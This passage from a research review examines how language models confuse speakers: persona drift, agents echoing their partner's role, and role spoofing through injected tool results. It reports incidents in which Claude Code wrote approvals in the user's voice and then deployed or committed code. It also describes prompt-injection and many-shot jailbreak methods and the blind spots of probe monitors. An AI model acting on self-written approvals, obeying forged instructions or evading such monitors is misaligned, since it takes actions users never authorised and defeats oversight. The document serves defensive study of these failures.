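None of the scores above measures this error separately. The study of novels tests only whether models can identify who spoke each quotation, and the memory tests score each answer as a whole. The binding experiments don't cover it either, because none of the people in their texts reports what someone else said. The stories used by Prakash and colleagues come closest, because the model has to separate what a character believes from what is true, but the characters learn things only by seeing them.

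## Misattributed messages and persona bleed in live conversations

A mistake about who is speaking can grow during a live conversation, because whatever the model writes becomes part of the context it reads next. The model may credit a message to someone who didn't send it. For example, Priya's assistant might write "yes, cancel it" and then cancel her booking because it thinks she wrote that. A different failure, *persona bleed*, occurs when the model takes on another speaker's character, views or identity in its own replies, as when an assistant haggling with a hotel's booking agent on Priya's behalf begins to promote the hotel's suites.

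### Claude answers for its user

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from January 2026 involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Dwyer asked it to preview a draft article and list the five worst errors. Claude listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second, Claude asked whether it should repeat an incomplete search for flights. It then answered its own question, thanking itself and saying that "I", which could only mean Dwyer, would check the missing routes by hand.

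Other users have described similar incidents. Edward James Young reported on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs in a loop, sometimes wrote itself messages beginning with "Human:" and followed them. Young saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A commenter there described a session in which Claude asked whether to commit some code and then wrote "Yes, please commit." When the commenter objected, Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it would disregard it.

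These anecdotes don't give a rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Dwyer suspects that people notice the problem only when Claude gives itself permission to do something bad. Claude's explanations are also weak evidence. It blamed Dwyer in one case and accepted the user's denial in the other, and it may have been guessing both times.

In each incident, Claude first writes a line in the user's voice and then acts as if the user had sent it. These two steps may have different causes.

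### A fault in the harness or in the model

In a follow-up that April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argued that the harness around the model labels text Claude wrote for itself as a user message. If so, Claude's reply about the typos correctly followed a role tag that wrongly named the user.

The other explanation is that the line stays in Claude's own message and is correctly tagged, but Claude treats it as the user's because it sounds like something a user would write. Ye and colleagues' results make this plausible, since style outweighed the tag in the models they probed. But their main test put users' messages inside tool results rather than the model's own replies, and they did not test Claude.

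Several details in the reports suggest that the fault was in the model, though none is decisive. In the LessWrong commenter's excerpt, the display at least marked the invented approval as Claude's, with the same bullet as Claude's other lines, while the user's real reply begins with a different symbol. The word "Human:" in Young's cases also suggests that the model wrote the user's turn. Serving software normally stops the model when it produces the special token that ends its message, but "Human:" written as ordinary text would not trigger that stop.

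Dwyer later added that people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, which made a fault specific to Claude Code less likely. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a 2026 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes Claude Opus 4.7 inventing user messages in that editor. The same post also mentions repeated messages saying that the previous response was interrupted. Another Cursor user, in *Cursor automatically injects "Your previous response was interrupted" after every response*, reported that the editor sent this message by itself. Finding the problem in Cursor therefore doesn't rule out a harness fault, because Cursor may have faults of its own.

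Dwyer also noted that the errors seem to cluster near the limit of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. This pattern fits both explanations, because models may track speakers less well at that length, and harnesses often shorten or summarise a conversation there and could lose the labels in the process.

Anthropic reported that a fault in Claude Code repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The fault can't explain Dwyer's first cases, because they predate the change that caused it. That change shipped on 26 March, according to a company statement quoted by Simon Willison (2026).

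Two other changes to Claude Code bear more directly on the dispute. Anthropic fixed a fault in the harness that made it treat messages from scheduled tasks and other services as keyboard input, so these messages can no longer approve a pending action in the agent's automatic mode. Anthropic also made notices about background tasks state that no human input has occurred, so that the agent would not act on approvals fabricated in the transcript. This second change suggests that Claude could read an approval into a conversation where nobody had given one. It also fits the LessWrong commenter's case, where a notice that a background agent had finished came just before "Yes, please commit."

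To settle a particular case, an investigator would need the exact input to the model's next step, including the role tags. If the typo message has a user tag there, the harness mislabelled it, but if it has an assistant tag, the model misread it. A screenshot isn't enough, because the program can display a message under one label and send it to the model under another.

Researchers could also use the same input for a controlled test. They could run the model on it many times without the harness, putting the sentence about the typos under the assistant tag in some runs and under the user tag in others, and count how often the model publishes the draft. If it publishes equally often in both versions, it is ignoring the tag. Starting the runs just before that sentence would show how often the model writes the user's line. Repeating those runs with a shorter conversation or without a background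 notice would show whether either change makes this rarer.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

A model that writes its user's next line has briefly left the assistant role. In *persona drift*, a model leaves its assigned character more gradually. Early research on this drift concerned characters assigned in a system prompt. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that models kept to such characters much less well after a few turns, and attributed this to *attention decay*, a gradual weakening of the model's attention to the system prompt.

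Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked whether the default assistant is itself a character that a model can drift away from. They studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built a map of characters from their activations:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role.
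3. Another language model judged how fully each answer played the role, and the team discarded answers that did not play it.
4. For each role, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers. They kept full and partial performances of a role separate, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.
5. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

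The leading component arranged the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between them. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators are near one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters are near the other. The team then measured where each model's ordinary answers, given as the default assistant, fell on each component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the end of the leading component, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other components.

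Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the component as similarity to the assistant. For their experiments they used a simpler direction that closely matches it, the *Assistant Axis*:

v = average activation of the default assistant − average of the fully played roles.

Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The axis therefore concerns the character the model plays in its replies and is distinct from the self-index, which marks the messages in the context that are the model's own.

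The axis measures how far a model is from its default, but not whose character it has taken on. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant. A low score therefore indicates drift, but it is evidence of persona bleed only if the model has also become more like the person it is talking to.

### Which conversations move a model

To see when models drift from the assistant persona without deliberate manipulation, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each pairing of a model with a simulated user, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the persona when helping with code or writing, and drifted furthest in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. They tended to drift when users confided emotional distress, demanded to know what the model experiences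 or asked it to write in a particular voice, while requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept them close to the persona.

The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So drift in these conversations seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on momentum from earlier drift. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they shape what the user says next. In one conversation with Qwen, the movement also reversed. A prompt cast Qwen as a broker who trades in inside information, and it moved away from the assistant persona and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, it was back in its usual range, and it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

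The team also gave Qwen one of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question and followed it with a harmful request. The farther the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. First answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

### Limiting the movement

To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues used a method they call *activation capping*. With the axis v scaled to length 1, and τ as the lowest position they allow, they change an activation h to

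h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the activation's position along the axis is 3, the minimum is −2, so the edit adds 2v and moves the activation up to 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is. Unlike ordinary steering, the edit does nothing while the model behaves like the assistant.

The team set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of role-playing and ordinary answers, roughly where an average assistant answer lies. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Without the cap, prompts that assign a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time in the three models. Capping reduced this rate by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

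The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped model questioned the user's theory and encouraged healthier behaviour. The user's messages were the same in both runs, so the cap must have changed the response. This doesn't show that the uncapped model had lost track of who believed what, since it could have correctly attributed the theory to the user and still agreed with it.

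### Agents that take their partner's role

Conversations between two agents test persona bleed more directly, because each agent has a distinct role that the other could adopt. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents, mostly between a customer and a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, private goals and tools, and saw only the other's messages. An agent echoes when it abandons its role and speaks or decides as its partner would. In one example, the customer's agent began offering the hotel's packages, and the hotel's agent accepted one of them.

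The researchers had GPT-4o look for echoing in completed conversations and checked 150 of its judgments by hand, finding 91.1% agreement. The echoing rate depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across the three sales settings, while GPT-5 did so in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying cars. Counting successful deals would not have revealed the problem, because 93% of all the conversations ended in a deal.

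Models that reasoned before each message echoed slightly less often (in 32.8% of conversations) than those that didn't (37.7%), and more reasoning made no further difference. Explicitly telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue did not solve the problem either. On average, echoing began around the agents' seventh or eighth turn, but around the third or fourth in GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which rarely echoed.

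Echoing is not necessarily imitation. Customers echoed more often than sellers, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may have prepared models mainly for the role of a business. A customer's agent that starts offering help may be copying the seller, or returning to its usual role as a helpful assistant, which resembles a seller's. Conversations between doctors and patients are some evidence against the second explanation, because a doctor also resembles a helpful assistant, yet most models showed no echoing there. A clearer test would give both agents roles unlike an assistant's, such as two rival buyers, and see whether each still adopts the other's goals.

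The most effective remedy was to make each agent state its role in a separate field with every message. This lowered echoing to an average of 9% in GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The averages above also include Gemini models, which the researchers could not test with this format, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### Does a role change what the model represents as true?

Persona bleed could be confined to a model's words, or it could reach the model's internal representation of what is true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI claims to be conscious, and another in which it talks about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Gemma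 had written neither. To measure the effect, they added up

φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)

over a set of questions, where φ is an answer's score along the direction. For questions on the subject of the conversation, the total went from positive to negative, so the model now represented the wrong answers as the more factual ones. It stayed positive for unrelated questions about science. The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, but on general facts it fell only from 99% to 95%.

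In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The representations swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The representations changed much less when the model wrote a science-fiction story at a user's request. The story was also in the assistant's message, so the assistant tag alone doesn't produce the large change. The size of the change seems to depend on whether the model speaks for itself or narrates an obvious fiction.

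*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much less internal change. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used probes to score false statements that each figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They set the average score of false statements to 0 and that of true statements to 1. A system prompt made the model adopt the identity every time, but changed its representation of truth only slightly. Even fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by the historical falsehoods only 14.2% of the time, and it often retracted them while still speaking as the character.

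Deeper training had more effect. Training a model on a written description of a character, and then on the character's reflections about itself, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the falsehoods 62.3% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned well beyond medicine, raised the scores of some false statements by 0.28. Most of these statements denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators.

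The two studies disagree less than they appear to because they measure different things. Lampinen and colleagues compare the scores of two answers, and a fairly small shift can reverse their order if the scores start close together. Sturgeon and colleagues measure how far a falsehood's score moves towards those of ordinary truths. They also found that when a model played a character, falsehoods the character would believe rose in score relative to those it would reject, so a prompted role leaves some internal trace.

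The contexts also differed. Gemma's contained messages under its own tag that repeatedly made the disputed claims, while Llama was usually only told whom to play. Repeating a claim in the first person may matter more than having a persona. Running Sturgeon and colleagues' probes after conversations like those of Lampinen and colleagues would test this.

### Can a model know who spoke and still imitate them?

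Persona bleed could happen because a model loses track of who wrote each message. If a customer's agent treats the seller's offers as its own earlier messages, making another offer is consistent with them. But a model could also adopt the seller's role while still tracking who wrote each message.

Some of the evidence favours knowing imitation. In the scripted argument, Gemma's representations switched sides whenever the role changed, which would be hard if it had merged the two speakers. But the side that had just spoken also changed each time, so the model might only have been following the latest opinion. Li and colleagues' guessing game also favours knowing imitation, since two models that recognised a few of their own messages ignored authorship when choosing which role to play.

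Having an agent state its role with every message could reduce echoing by reminding the agent of its role. If those statements stay in its context, they also label its earlier messages, so the remedy could instead work by helping the agent track which messages it wrote. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not examine activations, which might have distinguished the two explanations.

To test whether the model is imitating the seller or has lost track of who said what, researchers could run the same negotiations with an open-weight model that has a strong self-index, such as Qwen3.8-27B. After each turn, they would copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy who made each offer, so that the question could not influence the negotiation. If the model answers correctly both before and after the turn where it adopts the seller's role, it is imitating a speaker it can still identify. If its answers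 go wrong before that turn, it more likely adopted the role because it lost track of who made each offer.

Because both could result from something else, such as the length of the conversation, the researchers would then change each one separately. If the agent echoes because it loses track of who wrote what, giving the seller's messages the self-index values of the agent's own messages should increase echoing. If imitation doesn't require that loss, steering the agent from the customer's character towards the seller's, without editing the self-index, should produce echoing while the record of authorship stays intact. The controls for both would be random edits of the same size, as in Mogford's experiments.

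## Monitoring a model's view of who is speaking

The harness assembles the model's input, so it has a record of the role it gave each token. A program that monitors the model for mistakes about roles can use this record as ground truth and compare it with the roles inferred from the model's activations. A mistake should show up as a mismatch.

Edelman and colleagues built a detector on this idea for *role spoofing*, attacks in which text in a tool result impersonates the user. If Priya's assistant opened the airline's email, the detector would work as follows:

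1. The model reads the email, and the monitor copies its activations at each token.
2. A linear probe scores how little each token resembles tool output.
3. The monitor takes the highest score in the message.
4. The harness's record gives the true role, which here is tool. If the highest score exceeds a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents an attacker from hiding a short forgery in a long harmless text. The method also adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Asking the model who wrote each passage would be simpler, but its answers were unreliable when the attacker's text contained instructions on how to answer.

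### A probe that has never read a real conversation

The detector uses the probe that Edelman and colleagues trained on conversations of random tokens. They wrote these conversations in each model's chat format and drew the tokens almost uniformly from the vocabulary. The roles followed a plausible order, with a tool result after every tool call. Message lengths varied from 4 to 2,000 tokens, independently of the role.

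Each training run used 86,650 of these conversations. The team took eight tokens from tool messages and eight from user or assistant messages in each conversation, about 1.4 million tokens in total, and trained the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe's input was the activations from every layer, joined into one vector, so the team didn't have to choose a layer.

The test on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B used 2,156 clean conversations. The attacks ranged from user-style wording alone to complete forgeries with imitated markers. The team ran each attack eight times and kept only those the model obeyed at least once, which left 3,909 for Gemma and 6,743 for Qwen.

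In both models, the probe could catch more than 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. The team also set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and tested it on 1,000 injected and 1,000 clean conversations per model. The probe flagged every injected conversation and no clean ones. It also flagged every injection that told the model to attribute all text to a tool.

Edelman and colleagues compared the random-token probe with three others at false-positive rates between 0 and 1%. One followed the method of Ye and colleagues, which puts the same web text under different tags. The other two were trained directly on clean and injected tool results, but only one had injections with forged markers in its training data. The random-token probe did better than all three, and the probe trained without forged markers did worse than the one trained with them.

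The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random text. The probes trained on injections learned from only 800 conversations, or about 12,800 tokens, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap. Using all layers probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the team also tried that with the method of Ye and colleagues. For Gemma, using all layers worked best with that method, but the resulting probe was still worse.

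### Why random text may help

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show that shortcuts such as length and position can badly mislead a probe trained on realistic data. Researchers usually train an injection probe on runs in which an agent was attacked, using the moments just after the agent has read injected text as positive examples and the other moments in the same runs as negative ones.

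Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier could separate these moments with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without looking at the model, using seven numbers such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result. They then tested ordinary probes on six models against two kinds of harmless text: the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. In applications seen during training, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the first kind and 98% of the second. Adding such cases to the training data and using a different classifier lowered these rates to 17% and 11%, mostly because of the new data.

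Random conversations also remove many of the same shortcuts. They have no topic, commands or attack formatting, and a message's length is unrelated to its role.

There may be a further reason, which Edelman and colleagues did not test. A monitor needs a probe that makes the same mistake as the model, because a probe that always recovered the true tag would agree with the harness even during a successful attack and never raise an alarm. Style in the training text may pull the model's representation away from the tag, while the training label still names the tag. Training then favours a probe that finds any trace of the tag that style leaves intact. In random text the tag is the main evidence the model has, so the label and the model's representation should usually agree.

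### Five internal signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey obtained much weaker results with a score based on roles. They work for Operant AI, a security company, but the methods they compared came from other groups. They adapted five of them to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B:

- PIShield, a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones
- J-lens, which translates activations into words the model may be about to use, with a classifier that looks for concepts such as "fraud" and "injection"
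- Attention Tracker, which measures how far selected attention heads turn from the user's task to the untrusted text
- an exposure probe, trained to recognise that an agent has just read an injected tool result
- a role score, the average Systemness of up to 16 tokens in the untrusted text

For each model, the comparison used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. An attack counted as successful if the reply visibly followed the injected instructions. On Qwen, 800 attacks succeeded, and on Gemma, 569 did. The table gives the AUROC for all attacks, then for the successful and failed ones separately, always against the same harmless prompts.

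| Signal | Qwen, all | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role score | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

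PIShield and J-lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones in both models, while the other three signals detected successful attacks better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-lens respond when the model recognises an attack, which may also help it refuse. An attack that the model doesn't recognise could affect these two signals less and still change the reply. Attention Tracker and the role score are closer to measuring how much influence the untrusted text has.

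Successful and failed attacks also differ in wording and type, which could produce the same pattern. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some attacks by adding a sentence that presents the injected instruction as authoritative. These strengthened attacks made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The added sentence might raise Systemness by itself, but it is unlikely to explain why the role score did better on successful attacks, because the advantage was larger in Qwen (0.19) than in Gemma (0.05).

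### Why the results differ so much

The two teams used their probes to detect different things, so an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 in one study doesn't necessarily conflict with a probe in the other that catches 99% of attacks without a false alarm.

Edelman and colleagues looked for text in a tool message that resembled another role. Gupta and Tembey put the untrusted text inside the user message and measured whether it resembled system text. Comparing the role that text resembles with its assigned role, as Edelman and colleagues did, would not reveal a forged user request in Gupta and Tembey's setup, because both roles would be "user".

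The attacks were different too. Every attack in Edelman and colleagues' test imitated another speaker and had worked on the model at least once, while many of Gupta and Tembey's attacks didn't imitate anyone. For example, one told the model to act as "RootAuditBot" and list users' passwords, which is a blatant injection but not an impersonation.

Averaging also weakens the signal from a short attack. Suppose that a tool result has 400 tokens, including a forged command of 20, and that a probe scores the forged tokens 0.95 and the others 0.02. The highest score is 0.95, but the average is only

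(20 × 0.95 + 380 × 0.02) / 400 ≈ 0.07.

A sample of 16 tokens might miss the command altogether.

Gupta and Tembey trained their role probes on single passages and read one layer. Edelman and colleagues' own version of that method also did worse than their random-token probe on the same attacks, so the training explains some of the difference. Gupta and Tembey describe their role score as exploratory and say their results do not rank the original methods. Together, the two studies support mismatch detection for role spoofing but give little reason to use a role score as a general detector of prompt injection.

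### From a good score to a useful alarm

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the agents in Priya's company read 10,000 tool results a day, and 5 of them contain a spoofed message. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the monitor flags about 50 harmless results. Even if it catches all 5 attacks, only 5 of its 55 alarms, or 9%, are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

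π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where π is the share of tool results that contain an attack, TPR is the share of attacks that the monitor catches and FPR is its false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

False alarms also accumulate during a task. At the same 0.5% rate, an agent that reads 50 harmless results has a 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent.

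An AUROC doesn't show how well a monitor will work under such conditions, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out the injected goal in the AgentDojo benchmark. With a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the goal at least once in ten attempts. Another probe, with a threshold intended for 10% false alarms, had a false alarm rate of 18.7% on the test cases.

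Gao also gives a formula for how much clean data an operator needs. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most α, the operator needs

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

This comes to 598 cases for a rate of 0.5% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. By this standard, the 2,156 clean conversations in Edelman and colleagues' test could support a rate of about 0.14% per conversation at best. The evidence is weaker than that because 1,516 of the conversations came from a testbed built around 24 tasks and are not fully independent.

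The rate also depends on what an operator's tools return. A help desk's search tool may return hundreds of customer chats that read like user messages, and a monitor that reacts to such text could flag many of them. Edelman and colleagues did not report a separate test on harmless transcripts, and that would be the most informative next test of their detector. It matters because Kale and Vishwanath's probes, even after improved training, flagged a median of 33% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

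### What to do with an alarm

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on what happens after it. If Priya's colleagues were interrupted fifty times a day, they would soon start dismissing the alarms, but a program can check each alarm before any person sees it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a *cascade*, in which a probe runs first and a language model, which needs more compute, runs second. If the second check takes about a second, as Kale and Vishwanath assume, checking the 55 alarms in the example takes less than a minute a day.

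At a larger scale, the probe's quality matters again. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that if 1% of a million tool results were attacks, ordinary probes at the default threshold would send a median of 315,000 results to the second check, or about 88 hours of checking. Their improved probe would send 74,000, or about 21 hours.

A language model that reads the suspicious text can be manipulated by it. Anthropic avoids this in a separate safeguard for its coding agent, a classifier that judges the agent's proposed actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results, so text that an attacker plants in those results can't reach it directly. The classifier too works in two stages. The slower second stage reduced false positives on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaching actions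 that went undetected rose from 6.6% to 17%.

### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic already uses probes on tool results in many of its products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that inspect a tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Detecting a mismatch between roles is not their stated purpose. In Claude Code, a flagged result still reaches the agent, but with a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

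Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With reasoning switched on, the probes lowered the attacker's success rate from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4. But for Claude Mythos 5, the rate barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The results don't include false alarms, so they don't show how the probes would affect ordinary use.

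Edelman and colleagues' attacks suggest that newer models still need a monitor for spoofed roles, despite these low rates. In AgentDojo's office tasks, Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the attacker's tasks when a forged user message in a tool result requested them, and 28.6% when the real user did. The attacker could write any characters into the tool result. AgentDojo's normal format for tool results alters quotation marks and line breaks, and the attack did not succeed against Opus 5 in that format. But when tool results were in JSON, another common format, with quotation marks and line breaks also altered, Opus 5 followed the forged request 83.6% as often as a real one.

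Besides their format, the tests differ in their tasks, and Anthropic's attacker learned its attacks on earlier models. Edelman and colleagues' comparison with real requests measures impersonation better, because a model may refuse a harmful task no matter who asks for it.

### Mistakes a mismatch monitor would miss

A mismatch monitor needs access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open-weight model can install the monitor itself, but a company that uses Claude or GPT over the internet depends on the provider to install it.

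The method also can't detect harmful instructions that don't imitate another role. If the airline's email contains an instruction for all AI assistants to forward the booking to a certain address, the model may correctly treat it as part of a tool result and still follow it. The harness's record and the activations then agree, so there is no mismatch to detect. Edelman and colleagues describe this as an inherent limitation of their probes, so an operator would need another detector for such attacks.

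An attacker who knows about the monitor might also write a forgery that fools the model without raising the probe's score. This is a particular concern because it is still unclear how much the signals that role probes detect drive the model's behaviour. Kale and Vishwanath leave attacks designed against probes to future work, and Edelman and colleagues tested their probe on new injections but not on any optimised to evade it.

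There is no evidence yet that the method works for ordinary misattribution, such as Claude Code writing "Please deploy" and then treating the line as its user's. Edelman and colleagues' probe can't be expected to catch this, because it puts user and assistant text in the same class. Detecting it would require a probe that separates those two roles and a collection of real incidents with the exact input the model received. If the harness had put the wrong tag on the line, even that probe might not flag the error, because the record it relies on would contain the same error. The harness also has no record of who wrote each line of a group chat that Priya pastes into her message.

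## Making authorship clearer to the model

Developers can make each token's true role clearer to the model to try to prevent mistakes that a monitor would detect only after they happen. They can change the text, the input vectors, the position numbers, the architecture or the training, or edit activations while the model runs.

### Clearer markers in the text

The simplest remedy is a better marker, which leaves the network as it is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, compared ordinary text labels with new special tokens in Llama-2-13B. After fine-tuning the model on ordinary instructions, they hid commands to write "hacked" in the data it had to process and counted how often it did not comply. The attacks failed 50.8% of the time with text labels and 50.6% with special tokens. When the training data also contained attacks, the figures were 92.3% and 99.2%.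 Special tokens therefore helped only when the training data included attacks, which taught the model to use the markers.

Wu and colleagues also point out that only a few tokens carry a marker's information, so its influence may fade in a long text. The way attention divides its weight shows why. Suppose that a token looks back for its role tag, that the tag gets a score of s, and that n other tokens each get a score of 0. The tag's share of the attention is then

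e^s / (e^s + n).

With s = 5, the tag's share is 60% among 100 other tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000. A model can compensate by learning a higher score: with s = 12, the tag still gets 94% among 10,000. Fading is therefore a risk but not inevitable. Qwen3.8-27B's self-index, for example, hardly faded over the course of a message, though Li and colleagues tested only short messages.

### A role vector on every token

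If every token carries its role from the start, no token has to look for a tag. The harness knows each token's assigned role, so it can tell the network to compute

input = token vector + role vector.

The network then receives a different vector for the word "cancel" in Priya's message than in the airline's email. Nothing the airline types can change this, because the role vector isn't part of the text.

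Wu and colleagues call their version a segment embedding. It has one vector each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's output, and the model learns these vectors during fine-tuning. For Llama-2-13B, whose vectors have 5,120 numbers, this adds only 4 × 5,120 = 20,480 parameters. The table gives the percentage of attacks the model resisted.

| Training data | Place of the injected text | Text labels | Special tokens | With segment vectors |
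|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | End of the data | 50.8% | 50.6% | 66.4% |
| No attacks | Beginning and end | 47.1% | 50.7% | 61.1% |
| With attacks | End of the data | 92.3% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| With attacks | Beginning and end | 80.5% | 82.9% | 90.3% |

The advertised gain of "up to 15.75%" is the best case, the difference in percentage points between 66.35% and 50.60% in the first row. In the third row, where the training data contained similar attacks, the gain is 0.6 points. The other advertised figure, 18.68%, is the largest average gain for Llama-3-8B on a broader set of tests that also includes harmful requests and attempts to extract the system prompt.

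One of the attacks, a simple forgery, adds a fake reply to the real instruction and then a new instruction. Without attacks in the training data, the model resisted this 7.2% of the time with special tokens and 40.4% of the time with segment vectors. Most forgeries still succeeded with segment vectors, even though every forged token carried the vector for outside data.

Panickssery and Ackerman, who had earlier found Llama-3-8B's authorship vector, tested a similar idea against forged assistant messages. In *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs* (2025), they used a *many-shot jailbreak*, a user message that contains a long fake conversation in which an assistant keeps giving harmful answers or insulting the user. The more examples the message contains, the more readily the model continues the pattern. If p is the model's probability of a harmful reply after n examples, then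 roughly

−log p = C · n^(−α).

According to Panickssery and Ackerman, ordinary training against these attacks raises C but leaves α unchanged, so the number of examples an attacker needs grows only by a constant factor. Lowering α would help far more. An attacker who needs 100 examples at α = 0.5 would need 10,000 at α = 0.25 for the same success.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on about 2,000 examples, adding the model's own vector for the word "user" to user tokens and its vector for "assistant" to assistant tokens. This lowered α more than the same fine-tuning without the vectors. Adding them at nearly every layer, while removing the other role's direction, worked better than adding them only at the input. But the model became worse at learning from examples how to continue number sequences, a harmless task. The researchers describe the results as interim and suspect that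 role vectors would have fewer side effects if developers used them from the start of chat training.

In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) also propose adding the role at every layer, with a separate table of role vectors for each layer. They compare this to how transformers handle position. Early models added position information only at the input, while many newer ones apply it inside the attention of every layer.

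### Rotating the vectors of data

Adding a role vector moves every token of that role by the same amount. Later layers could cancel this by subtracting one fixed vector. The method in *ASIDE*, by Egor Zverev and colleagues, instead rotates the vectors of tokens that the model should treat as data, and leaves those of instructions alone. It splits each token vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

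(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁).

Suppose the vector for "cancel" is (3, 1). In an instruction it stays (3, 1), and in data it becomes (−1, 3). The two versions have the same length, √10, and are at right angles, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. If "book" is (2, −2), its data version is (2, 2). "Cancel" has moved by (−4, 2) and "book" by (0, 4), so subtracting the same vector from both would not undo both changes.

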